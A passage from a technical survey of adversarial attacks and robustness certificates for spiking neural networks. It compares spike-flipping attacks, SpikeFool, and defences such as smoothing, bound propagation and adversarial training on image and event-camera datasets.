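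Gaussian smoothing has no such limit, although large radii need many runs. Its L2 radius is also a valid L1 radius, because a perturbation's L2 size never exceeds its L1 size. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_a=0.9$, a directly coded SNN would be safe up to 0.32 in L1, while four-step rate coding with the same $p_a$ gives 0.1 under the tighter bound. Gaussian noise may make a high $p_a$ harder to reach, so both methods would have to be tested on the same images to determine which certifies more. Rate coding has the practical advantage that its encoder already supplies the noise.

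The certificate also requires that the attacker change the image before the encoder draws its spikes. The proof does not bound how much $f$ can change when someone flips a spike after encoding. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) argues more generally that smoothing certifies the space in which the noise is added, and recommends that researchers report the location of the perturbation.

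Predictable random numbers create almost the same problem. Suppose the encoder reuses a seed that the attacker knows. A four-step encoding of a CIFAR-10 image uses 12,288 random numbers, and about 48 of them lie within one grey level above the intensity they are compared with. Brightening those intensities by one level adds about 48 spikes that the attacker can predict, with an L1 perturbation of only 0.19. With fresh random numbers, the same change would add fewer than one spike on average.

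The guarantee applies to the averaged prediction, so it does not cover a system that encodes each image only once. If $p_a$ is 0.6, a single run gives another answer 40% of the time, even without an attack.

### Certificates from bound propagation

Liang and colleagues had already taken a different approach to certification in 2022. Their first method, S-IBP, starts from "unstable" input spikes, which may be 0 or 1, and propagates intervals through the network to compute the upper and lower voltage limits mentioned earlier.

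Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 has one certain input spike with weight 0.6 and two unstable ones with weights 0.5 and −0.3. Its voltage lies between 0.3 and 1.1, so its output is unstable too. The neuron resets to 0 if it fires and can otherwise keep a voltage just below 1, so the interval for its voltage before leakage widens to between 0 and 1 at the next step. This widening accumulates over layers and time steps.

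S-CROWN, the second method, gives tighter bounds by tracking how outputs depend on inputs. It encloses the jump at each threshold between two straight lines, then works backward from the output layer to express a lower bound on the output as a linear function of the input spikes. If the correct class stays ahead at the bound's worst-case value, the prediction stays the same for every combination of the unstable spikes.

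For event data, the guarantee covers only the chosen cells. It covers the whole L-infinity range for a rate-coded image, but only for one draw of the random numbers. The next draw may produce any pattern of spikes, and Liang and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee robustness for the image as a whole. Direct coding avoids this problem.

The team tested two types of small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and N-MNIST. One type had three fully connected layers, and the other had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The team used the S-CROWN limit mainly as a training loss and measured the benefit by attacking 300 examples per dataset.

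| Convolutional network | Clean error, before → after | Error under strongest attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% → 4.0% | 50.7% → 13.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.3% → 16.7% | 52.3% → 34.3% |
| N-MNIST | 1.3% → 4.3% | 49.0% → 12.0% |

These improvements are large, but they were measured under one type of attack, and the results are not certified accuracies. Under the weakest attack on Fashion-MNIST, the new training raised the error from 19.7% to 22.0%.

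The method takes longer to train with more time steps. The networks classify over ten steps, but Liang and colleagues propagated limits through only three during training, because longer sequences made the limits too loose. An epoch with three steps took 7.7 times as long as ordinary training, and one with five took 12.9 times as long. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) also addresses the efficiency of formal proofs for SNNs. Smoothing only requires running the trained network, so Mukhoty and colleagues could certify a 34-layer network on ImageNet-100.

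## Flipping a fixed number of encoded spikes per time step

The L1 certificate for rate-coded images does not cover attacks that change spikes after the encoder has drawn them. One such attack, the Sparse Encoding Attack from the 2025 paper by Mukhoty and colleagues on signed rate encoding, can flip up to $k$ entries of the encoded input at each time step. The budget counts changed entries, so for binary spikes its L0 and L1 sizes are equal.

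### Earlier attacks on spikes

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran, 2018), the first study of adversarial examples for spiking networks, limited the Hamming distance (the number of entries that differ) between the original and altered inputs, counted over the whole input instead of per time step. One attacker could only add spikes, another could only remove them, and a third could do both. They attacked a small network with 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16 × 16 handwritten digit, connected directly to output neurons that fire with a probability that depends on their voltage.

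The attack uses a greedy search. It targets the wrong class with the lowest likelihood under the network, then repeatedly makes the single flip that most raises that likelihood until the budget runs out. On a task with two digits and eight time steps, 10 flips among 2,048 entries cut accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Training on attacked inputs raised it to 87%.

In 2020, Liang and colleagues replaced this trial and error with gradients. Their converter scales the absolute gradients to between 0 and 1 and uses each scaled value as the probability of selecting that entry. A selected entry moves in the direction of its gradient unless that would take it outside the range 0 to 1. The attack repeats this for up to 25 rounds. On N-MNIST, the random selection discarded over 96% of the entries with a nonzero gradient, but the number of flips still depends on the gradients and the random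 draw.

If the gradient is zero everywhere, the attack flips entries at random, each with a recommended probability of 5%. On the 15-bin N-MNIST grid that Liang and colleagues use, this averages about 1,700 flips in one round. In the first round, the gradient was zero everywhere for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings, and for 256 when the network was trained with a different loss function.

Their only limit on perturbation size is a cap on the average L2 change per entry, set to 0.08 in the strictest tests. The published formula divides the L2 size by the number of entries, so even flipping every cell of that grid would give only 0.005, and the cap would never apply. But the cap did lower some success rates, so they probably used the root mean square instead. The cap would then allow about 220 flips, far fewer than one random round makes.

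### One gradient, k flips per step

The Sparse Encoding Attack fixes the number of flips in advance. It first encodes the image as spikes $z_i^{(t)}$, for entry $i$ at time step $t$. It then runs the network once and computes the gradient $g_i^{(t)}$ of the loss for the correct label. The next step finds the change, if any, that would raise the loss and leave a valid spike:

$$\hat\delta_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_i^{(t)}>0 \text{ and } z_i^{(t)}=0\\ -1 & \text{if } g_i^{(t)}<0 \text{ and } z_i^{(t)}=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

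The product $\hat\delta_i^{(t)} g_i^{(t)}$ is the predicted gain in loss. Within each time step, the attack keeps only the $k$ changes with the largest gains.

Mukhoty and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels that both spike, so $z=(1,1)$, with a gradient of $(-0.5,\,1)$ and $k=1$. The second pixel has the larger gradient, but it is already 1 and cannot increase. Flipping the first pixel to 0 gives a predicted gain of 0.5, so the attack returns $(0,1)$.

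These flips are optimal if the loss is linear, as in the six-cell example. The attack computes its gradient only once, which makes it fast but means it does not account for how flips interact. Selecting the top $k$ of $d$ entries takes time proportional to $d+k$, so the attack is only slightly slower than FGSM.

This attack also needs more access than an attack on the photograph. The attacker must be able to read and change the particular random spikes the network is about to receive. Mukhoty and colleagues consider this realistic because the encoder need not be part of the model.

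### Signed rate coding

The same paper introduces signed rate coding, a new encoder that accepts negative values. Ordinary rate coding needs intensities between 0 and 1, which rules out subtracting the dataset's average intensity from each pixel, a routine step that makes training easier. In signed rate coding, a positive value $x$ produces a spike of +1 with probability $x$, and a negative value produces a spike of −1 with probability $|x|$. For example, a pixel of 0.3 in a colour channel with an average of 0.42 becomes −0.12, so it emits a −1 in 12% of time steps instead of a +1 in 30%.

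On CIFAR-10, the share of input entries with a spike falls from 48% to 22%, and clean accuracy at four time steps rises from 78.79% to 82.05%. Mukhoty and colleagues attribute the gain to less randomness in the encodings, but their measurements only partly support this. The average number of entries that differ between two encodings of the same CIFAR-10 image falls only from 994 to 942 per step. On CIFAR-100, this number rises from 953 to 964, yet clean accuracy improves more than on CIFAR-10, by 4.18 points.

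For signed spikes, the attack sets each selected entry to the sign of its gradient. Reversing a spike has twice the predicted gain of adding one at the same gradient magnitude, and both count as one change in L0, so reversals tend to rank high. The attack never deletes a spike, because either +1 or −1 always has a higher predicted gain than 0.

### Results on small and large images

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a rate-coded network with ordinary training and four time steps. Each step has 3,072 entries.

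| Attack | Share of entries flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 78.79% |
| 2 flips per step | 0.07% | 69.60% |
| 10 flips per step | 0.33% | 44.31% |
| 20 flips per step | 0.65% | 28.74% |
| 64 flips per step | 2.1% | 11.64% |
| FGSM on the image, 8/255 | – | 44.83% |
| PGD on the image, 8/255, eight steps | – | 38.87% |

Ten well-chosen flips lowered the network's accuracy by 34 points. Two random encodings of the same image differ in far more entries than that, so which entries change matters more than how many.

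The same budget has little effect on ImageNet-100, where accuracy falls from 71.22% to 67.06% with 10 flips per step and to 64.64% with 20, while PGD at 8/255 reduces it to 11.04%. An ImageNet-100 input has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so matching the share of entries that 10 flips change on CIFAR-10 would take 490 flips per step. The L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so the total change it permits grows with image size, whereas a fixed $k$ permits the same number of flips at any size. The ImageNet-100 network also has a different architecture, which may account for part of the gap.

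### Converting 8/255 into ten flips

Mukhoty and colleagues chose $k=10$ to match an image attack at 8/255, using their conversion, which assumes independent encodings. That conversion understates the number of changed spikes, which can reach 96 per step when the encodings share random numbers.

Suppose an attacker brightens two pixels, of intensity 0.2 and 0.8, by 0.1 each. The conversion assigns +0.06 to the first and −0.06 to the second, which total zero flips. With shared random numbers, the attack changes an average of 0.2 spikes per step. The conversion also gives only about 4 flips for signed coding at 8/255, although up to 96 are possible under either encoder with shared random numbers.

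Another way to compare the budgets is to find how many flips lower accuracy as much as PGD does. The last column below gives estimates of this number, interpolated from the accuracies that Mukhoty and colleagues report for rate-coded CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training.

| Time steps | PGD, 8/255 | 10 flips per step | 20 flips per step | Flips per step that match PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.87% | 44.31% | 28.74% | about 13 |
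| 6 | 35.42% | 46.28% | 31.61% | about 17 |
| 8 | 32.94% | 48.00% | 33.02% | about 20 |
| 10 | 30.73% | 47.54% | 33.31% | more than 20 |

The paper's conversion would give 10 in every row because it does not depend on the number of time steps. The matching number actually rises with more steps, because they average out the encoding noise and so help the image attacker.

Even these matches are probably too low, because the PGD attack was weak. At 16/255, it reduced the accuracy of the network with four time steps to 23.85%, while single-step FGSM reduced it to 16.80%. A similar network with eight time steps kept only 14.66% accuracy under the 50-step attack by Liu and colleagues, compared with 32.94% in the table.

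Comparing 10 flips with 8/255 puts the spike attacker at a disadvantage, although Mukhoty and colleagues call the comparison fair. The fact that PGD does more damage than 10 flips is therefore not evidence that attacks on encoded spikes are weaker. With 64 flips, still fewer than 96, accuracy falls close to the 10% expected from guessing. A budget of 96 flips would not make the comparison fair either, because only the spike attacker can choose which spikes to change.

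The paper's explanation of its training results also relies on this conversion. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with 5 flips per step worked much better with signed coding than with ordinary rate coding. Mukhoty and colleagues suggest that 5 flips were enough for signed coding, where 8/255 converts to 4 flips, but too few for ordinary coding, where it converts to 10. If the image attack can change up to 96 spikes under both encoders, this explanation has little support.

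### Higher accuracy under attack than without

The networks trained on the Sparse Encoding Attack with signed coding have the best and strangest results in the paper. The table shows results for these networks, except in the second column, which gives the clean accuracy of signed-coding networks with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean | 10 flips per step | 20 flips per step | PGD, 8/255 |
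|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.05% | 79.06% | 80.18% | 75.77% | 51.87% |
| SVHN | 89.44% | 83.98% | 92.27% | 87.21% | 65.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.74% | 50.35% | 58.53% | 54.66% | 27.08% |

On all three datasets, 10 flips per step raise accuracy above clean accuracy. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy increases with the budget at first, from 79.99% at two flips to 81.21% at six. Accuracy still rises when averaged over ten encodings, from 82.70% on clean inputs to 85.67% at 10 flips.

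These scores account for most of the method's apparent lead. Over all six test conditions on CIFAR-10, the network averages 70.25%, nearly 12 points more than the best signed-coding network trained any other way. Without the two spike-flipping tests, its average is 66.4%, and the lead shrinks to less than a point.

Clean accuracy may have fallen because the training objective uses only attacked inputs, which leaves clean ones unfamiliar to the network. But this doesn't explain why, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, the network classifies attacked inputs more accurately than a network with ordinary training classifies clean ones. The attack seems to add information about the correct class.

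Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers trained and tested on FGSM, and named it label leaking. The attack computes its gradient from the correct label and, in a single step, turns that gradient into a simple, predictable change. A network that sees many such changes with the correct labels during training can learn to infer the label from the change. It can do the same at test time because the test attack also uses the correct label.

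Signed coding may make the attack's changes especially easy to recognise. A clean pixel above the average never emits a −1, and one below it never emits a +1. When the attack reverses a spike, the pixel can emit both signs within four time steps, which a clean pixel never does. The new sign matches the sign of the gradient, which depends on the label. Under ordinary rate coding, an added or removed spike looks much more like encoding noise. This explanation is untested, but it fits the results for rate coding, where the network trained on the attack had 75.30% accuracy on clean inputs and 55.33% at 10 flips.

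A similar result outside spiking networks shows how misleading such scores can be. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on a one-step attack that could change 20 pixels. Its accuracy was 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% under that attack, but 0% under Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines several stronger sparse attacks. They attribute this failure to the one-step attack often choosing less damaging pixels, so the network never learns to withstand changes to more damaging ones. Training on a 20-step attack instead gave 36.2% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack.

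The signed-coding network has not failed that badly in any published test, and its 51.87% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 suggests some robustness. But PGD perturbs the image and does not choose which spikes to flip, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would perform against the best attack with 10 flips per step.

### A stronger test

Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label. In their tests this removed label leaking, as did using a multi-step attack. Changing the label alone may not be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in attacks built without the correct label. A multi-step attack is also a harder test. One ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks kept 74.5% accuracy under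 a one-step attack of 8 grey levels, but only 3.0% under a multi-step attack of the same size.

For the spiking network, a multi-step attack could flip one entry per time step, recompute the gradient on the altered spikes and repeat until it has used all 10 flips. An image should count as misclassified if the network gets it wrong at any point, including before the first flip. The attack should also try deleting signed spikes, which the one-step rule never does. Because the gradient depends on the surrogate curve, the attack should use several curves. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) does this by trying each curve in turn until one succeeds.

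A search without gradients would be a useful check. On a signed CIFAR-10 input with four time steps, the greedy method of Bagheri and colleagues would have to try 24,576 changes per round, since each of the 12,288 entries has two alternative values. Using all 40 flips would take nearly a million runs per image, so this is practical only for a small sample or a shortlist of entries. Computing the flips on a separately trained network and applying them to the network being tested would take less computation, and the tested network would not have learned to recognise the other network's gradients.

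If accuracy stays near 79% on CIFAR-10 under all of these attacks, the training method works and the odd scores are harmless. A large drop would mean the network had learned to recognise one particular attack.

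## L1 minimisation on event-camera recordings with SpikeFool

Event-camera recordings need no encoder, so an attacker who can edit a recording controls exactly which spikes the network receives. SpikeFool, which Büchel and colleagues published in 2022, searches for the fewest edits that cause a misclassification. It works on binary grids, where the L1 size of a perturbation is the number of events added or removed. Some earlier attacks on event recordings had no count of added or removed events.

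### Frames, corners and dashes

In *DVS-Attacks*, Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021) drew simple shapes into recordings. Their frame attack makes every border pixel fire events of both signs at every time step. The corner attack fills a few pixels in one corner, tries the other corners if the network still answers correctly, and then enlarges the shape. The dash attack moves only two neighbouring pixels around the edge. A fourth attack, the Sparse Attack, follows the gradient instead.

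The paper assesses stealth visually and reports no perturbation sizes. The geometry implies that a frame fills up to 264 cells per time step on N-MNIST and 1,016 on DVS-Gesture, while a single dash fills four. But the published pseudocode never erases failed dashes, so many may accumulate in recordings that are hard to attack.

Marchisio and colleagues tested the attacks against two filters designed to remove camera noise. The background activity filter keeps an event only if a nearby pixel fired shortly before, because real motion triggers neighbouring pixels together. The mask filter counts the events at each pixel and discards those from any pixel whose count exceeds a threshold. The table shows accuracy on DVS-Gesture, where the network scored 92.04% on clean recordings.

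| Attack | No filter | Background activity filter, best setting | Mask filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Attack | 15.15% | over 90% | recovers |
| frame | 9.85% | little gain | recovers |
| corner | 0% | 15.15% | recovers |
| dash | 0% | 28.41% | recovers |
| moving dash | 7.95% | 59.09% | 71.21% or less |

The pixels of a frame or dash fire side by side, so the background activity filter treats their events as real. But they also fire constantly, so the mask filter finds them easily. The moving dash avoids this by shifting after a set number of time steps (50 in the table), before any pixel has fired often enough to be silenced. A mask threshold of 25 catches it, but also silences pixels that recorded the gesture. On N-MNIST, the moving dash lowered accuracy by more than 65 points even with the best filter settings.

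The filters look much better against the Sparse Attack. *R-SNN* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) reports 91.67% accuracy on DVS-Gesture and 94% on N-MNIST with the background activity filter in place, even when the attacker includes the filter in the gradient computation. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the filter either keeps or drops each event, so the gradient gives little indication of how to get an event through. A two-pixel dash that uses no gradient defeats the same filter.

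### How SparseFool finds a sparse change

SpikeFool adapts *SparseFool*, an image attack by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018). Finding the fewest pixels that change a classification is computationally intractable in general, so *SparseFool* minimises the L1 size of the perturbation instead. A simpler L1 attack had fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. But it pushed pixels far outside the valid range, and clipping them back reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping inside the attack's loop did not help either.

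SparseFool builds the valid range into the search. Each round has three steps.

1. An existing attack called DeepFool finds a nearby misclassified point $x_B$, just across the decision boundary. DeepFool measures distance in L2.
2. The attack replaces the boundary near $x_B$ with a flat plane. The direction perpendicular to the plane is $w$, the gradient of the rival class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score, both taken at $x_B$.
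3. A solver finds the smallest L1 change $r$ that reaches the plane without leaving the valid range:

$$\min_r \|r\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top(x+r)=w^\top x_B,\qquad l\le x+r\le u.$$

The solver starts with the pixel whose weight in $w$ is largest in absolute value and moves it as far as necessary to reach the plane. If the pixel reaches its limit first, the solver leaves it there and continues with the next largest weight. Suppose three pixels have intensities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 and weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, and reaching the plane requires a weighted change of 1.8. The first pixel would have to rise by 0.9 but can rise by only 0.6 before reaching its limit of 1, which contributes 1.2. Darkening the second pixel by 0.4 contributes the remaining 0.6. The total L1 change is 1.0, and the third pixel does not change.

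Real decision boundaries are curved, so the new point may still have its old label. If it does, the attack starts another round from there. The attack can also aim past the boundary, at $x+\lambda(x_B-x)$ with $\lambda\ge1$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack faster and more reliable but changes more pixels.

SparseFool fooled four ImageNet classifiers on every image by changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. It does not always find the smallest change. On CIFAR-10 it altered 1.07% to 1.27% of the pixels, while a much slower search needed only 0.15% to 0.2%. Modas and colleagues explain that the L1 solution found by treating the decision boundary as flat is often suboptimal unless the image is already close to the boundary.

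### What SpikeFool changes

A spiking network's output is a count of spikes, which stays constant until some neuron crosses its threshold. Close to the decision boundary, DeepFool takes very small steps, which may not change any count. Büchel and colleagues therefore set a minimum step size, $\eta$. Without it, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings.

The valid range becomes 0 to 1 for every cell, and the attack rounds the solver's result to whole events in each iteration. Aiming past the decision boundary helps keep the result across it after rounding. In the earlier six-cell example, an attacker who needed a gain of 0.8 flipped one cell fully and moved another by 0.4, which rounded down to 0. With $\lambda=1.25$, the target gain becomes 1.0 and the second cell moves by 0.8. This rounds up to a full flip, for a total gain of 1.1.

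SpikeFool computes gradients by backpropagating through all time steps with a surrogate derivative. In the 2021 version of the paper, this derivative is nonzero for every neuron whose voltage is above 0.5, where the firing threshold is 1. Büchel and colleagues say their choice of surrogate avoids the vanishing gradients that Liang and colleagues reported.

SpikeFool minimises L1 because this encourages sparse changes, limiting the number of events added or removed. An L-infinity limit cannot do this on a binary grid. SpikeFool uses L2 only through DeepFool, to locate the decision boundary. Its results are reported as L0, which equals L1 on these grids.

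### Results on digits and gestures

The N-MNIST recordings again have 60 time bins. For DVS-Gesture, which the paper calls IBM Gestures, the team used 200-millisecond slices divided into 20 bins, giving 655,360 cells per slice. The networks use non-leaky neurons and have a modest clean accuracy of about 85% on N-MNIST and 84% on gestures. The team calculated success rates only on recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack.

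| Dataset | Attack | Success | Median cells changed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.2, λ = 2 | 99.53% | 256 | 24.9 s |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.5, λ = 2 | 99.88% | 272 | 12.0 s |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 0.69 s |
| N-MNIST | Sparse Attack | 74.41% | 32,300 | 0.64 s |
| Gestures | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 1 | 97.61% | 116 | 2.9 s |
| Gestures | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 2 | 99.87% | 200 | 2.4 s |
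| Gestures | SpikeFool, η = 0.1, λ = 3 | 100% | 311 | 2.6 s |
| Gestures | Liang and colleagues | 99.77% | 1,346 | 0.53 s |
| Gestures | Sparse Attack | 92.44% | 227,343 | 0.14 s |

The paper describes SpikeFool's perturbations as up to 11 times smaller than those of Liang and colleagues. The figure of 11 comes from the setting with the lowest success rate. At nearly equal success rates on gestures, SpikeFool changes about one-seventh as many cells as their attack. On N-MNIST, it changes about 30% as many, but is 17 to 36 times slower.

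The Sparse Attack changed 23% of the N-MNIST grid and 35% of the gesture grid. Büchel and colleagues, who ran their own implementation, attribute this to the attack's lack of rounding and bounds. L0 counts a cell as changed even if its value moved by only 0.01, which may be why Marchisio and colleagues saw so little change in their images. The L1 size would have shown whether the changes were large or tiny.

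L1 geometry may explain only part of SpikeFool's advantage. The supplement tests a version of PGD that treats each cell as a spike probability, averages gradients over ten random draws, and then flips cells one by one, like the team's earlier PGD attack. On the gesture data, this attack needed a median of 303 flips for a 99.22% success rate, close to SpikeFool's 311 at λ = 3. On N-MNIST it needed 839 flips, three times as many as SpikeFool. It took several times longer than SpikeFool on both datasets. The paper does not test a version of SpikeFool that minimises L2 or L-infinity, so it does not isolate the effect of the norm.

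Nearly all of SpikeFool's edits are insertions, an average of 214 per N-MNIST recording with η = 0.5. It puts most of the new events near the beginning, probably because a neuron without a leak stores their effect until the end of the recording. Early and late insertions add equally to a count of events, so the attacker can choose the most useful time without raising the count. The new events often form small clusters in key areas of the image. These clusters might pass a background activity filter more easily than scattered events, but Büchel and colleagues did not test any filters.

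Later attacks are sparser than SpikeFool. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports a newer method whose median perturbation was 38% to 60% smaller than SpikeFool's. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) reached 100% success on both N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*.

### From simulation to a chip

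Büchel and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware. They used Speck2b, a SynSense prototype chip with 327,000 neurons and a built-in event camera. Each neuron updates when an input arrives rather than at clocked time steps. The team fed recorded gestures to the chip as timed events instead of using its camera.

To fit the gesture network on the chip, the team reduced its weights to 8 bits and left out batch normalisation, a rescaling step whose constants the chip does not support. They also divided each 200-millisecond slice into 100 bins instead of 20 to approximate the chip's continuous time. The finer bins made attacks harder to find, and SpikeFool's success rate in simulation was 93.28%.

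On the chip, 88.05% of 777 attacked slices were misclassified, a net loss of about 6% of the successful attacks. The successful attacks changed the number of events by a median of 903, an increase of 9.3%. That is far more than the 200 flips needed on the coarser grid, though the two networks also differ.

An attack that worked in simulation could have failed on the chip for several reasons. The chip's weights are less precise, and it buffers events when many arrive at once, which can reorder or drop some. Converting the binned attack back into timed events also loses information and leaves out the attack's few event removals. SpikeFool stops as soon as the simulated network misclassifies the input, so even a small difference on the chip can restore the correct answer.

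### Patches that work on any recording

SpikeFool needs the recording in advance and takes seconds to attack a fraction of a second of data. The team's universal patches avoid both problems. The team computed one patch for each target gesture, using time bins of 0.5 milliseconds, and placed it at random within the area where the person moves. A patch succeeded if the network classified a recording of another gesture as the target gesture. For comparison, the team made random patches of the same size in which each pixel had a 50% chance of firing at each time step.

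| Target gesture | Patch, simulation | Patch, chip | Random patch, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% |
| air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | 12.6% |
| right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 81.3% | 0% |
| left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% |
| arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| average of all 11 | 77.0% | 67.7% | 19.1% |

The random patches show how much of each result comes from the network's existing bias toward the target class. The network classifies almost any burst of events near the right hand as a right-hand wave, so the computed patch raised the success rate by only 18 points over a random patch. When the target was a clockwise circle, the computed patch usually worked even though random patches never did.

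The network relies heavily on where a gesture takes place. Moving a patch far from its intended position usually made the network output the gesture associated with the new position. Larger networks that recognise a gesture anywhere in the image might therefore resist these patches better.

The arm-roll patch failed on the chip because most of its events came in an initial burst that the chip could not fully process. The remaining events looked more like hand clapping, which happens in the same place. Büchel and colleagues suggest limiting the number of events in a patch, which would amount to a budget set by the hardware. They report no patch sizes, but say that patches need many more events than SpikeFool does.

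Raptis and Stratigopoulos later reported an average success rate of 87.6% for a universal pattern, compared with 77% for these patches. Their attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as a success.

### Adversarial training

The team also trained gesture networks with TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs, with a parameter β setting the strength of the penalty. SpikeFool is too slow to run on every training batch, so they trained with five steps of PGD under an L-infinity limit of 0.5 and used SpikeFool for the final test.

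| β | Clean accuracy | SpikeFool success | Median cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.23% | 98.19% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 1,316 |

With β = 0.05, the attack still succeeds almost every time but needs more than three times as many flips, and clean accuracy falls by 4 points. Raising β to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by another 2 points without further increasing the median number of flips. The training limit of 0.5 is an odd choice for binary data because it is exactly the rounding point, so whether a cell at the limit flips depends on how the software rounds ties. A defence trained on attacks that clearly allow whole flips might do better.

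Training against L-infinity attacks had a smaller effect on images. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues found that it raised the share of pixels SparseFool had to change from 1.27% to 2.44%. They considered this a slight improvement, although the share nearly doubled.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

Adversarial training barely changed SpikeFool's success rate without a limit on flips, but it raised the median number of flips needed to fool the network. With a budget of 1,000 flips, SpikeFool would have fooled the ordinary gesture network on more than half of the recordings and the β = 0.05 network on fewer than half. One run of a minimising attack is enough to calculate the success rate at every budget, provided that the researchers publish the whole distribution of flip counts. Büchel and colleagues plot this distribution for two experiments, and a minority of recordings needed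 a very large number of added events.

Lun and colleagues' retest of SpikeFool shows that a median alone can be misleading. They attacked 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset, each divided into ten time bins. Their networks for N-MNIST and gestures had higher accuracy. The table gives SpikeFool's success rates when the attacker uses the surrogate curve from training.

| Dataset | Fewer than 200 flips | Fewer than 800 flips | No limit on flips | Median flips |
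|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 15% | 93% | 97% | 356 |
| DVS-Gesture | 3% | 16% | 69% | 1,908 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 19% | 70% | 100% | 491 |

On DVS-Gesture, SpikeFool failed on 31 of the 100 recordings, so the median of 1,908 flips covers only the 69 easier ones. Measuring the success rate at a fixed budget avoids this problem because every failure counts against the attack. At 800 flips the success rate is 16%, which readers can compare directly with the rate for any other attack at the same limit.

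The retest also shows that the original median of 200 flips is weak evidence about gesture recognition in general, because it came from a small network and 200-millisecond slices. The retest used a stronger network and whole recordings.

SpikeFool stops just past the decision boundary, but an attacker with a fixed budget of 1,000 events can keep adding events after the first error to make the misclassification more robust. This robustness matters when an attack has to work on different hardware, as it did on Speck2b.

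## Sparse attacks on binary event frames and spoken digits

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* retested SpikeFool at fixed budgets and introduced a stronger method, the sparse dynamic attack. The attack flips cells of a binary grid until the network makes an error, then undoes the flips that aren't needed to cause the error. The budget is the number of flips, so the perturbation's L0 and L1 sizes are equal.

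### How the sparse dynamic attack works

The attack is designed to reduce the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Each round has three steps.

1. The software computes the gradient of the lead at every cell. It discards cells that it has already flipped and cells whose only possible flip would widen the lead. From the rest it takes the cells with the largest gradients: 10 in the first round, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on.
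2. It flips each candidate on its own, runs the network and measures how the lead changes. This measurement is called a finite difference. The gradient forecasts the effect of a tiny change, while the finite difference gives the effect of a whole flip.
3. It applies every flip that did not widen the lead, all at once. If the network still answers correctly, another round begins, up to a limit of 500.

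Suppose three candidates change the lead by −0.3, +0.1 and 0 when tested alone. The attack flips the first and third and rejects the second. A stricter test would also reject the third, but accepting flips with no measured effect is useful in a spiking network because two flips that do nothing alone may cause a spike together, as in the earlier example of a neuron with two silent inputs.

The gradient keeps the number of tests manageable. An attack on CIFAR10-DVS takes about 12 rounds on average, and 12 rounds require testing 780 candidates. Testing all 327,680 cells once would take 420 times as many runs.

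The list of candidates has to grow, or the attack can get stuck. If all ten candidates fail the test, the input stays the same, so the next gradient selects the same ten again. When Lun and colleagues fixed the list at ten, the attack succeeded on only 12 of 100 recordings. Its median was 12.5 flips, by far the lowest in the paper, because only the easiest recordings counted towards it.

After the first misclassification, the attack sorts its flips by measured effect and tries to undo the weakest. A binary search undoes the weaker half, checks whether the input is still misclassified, and then tries a larger or smaller group. For 780 flips this takes about ten runs. The search assumes that if undoing a large group preserves the error, undoing a smaller one would too, which may not hold in a spiking network. It also can't skip a necessary flip, so the result is sparse but not necessarily minimal.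 If the two flips from the neuron example come first in the order and both are necessary, the attack removes nothing, even if all the later flips are unnecessary.

Lun and colleagues added the components one at a time on CIFAR10-DVS. The last row uses their potential-dependent surrogate gradient, the curve fitted to the network's voltages.

| Version | Success within 800 flips | Median flips |
|---|---|---|
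| gradient ranking only | 69% | 450 |
| with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 72% | 450 |
| with finite-difference tests | 75% | 389.5 |
| with removal of weak flips | 78% | 351.5 |
| with the fitted surrogate curve | 82% | 303 |

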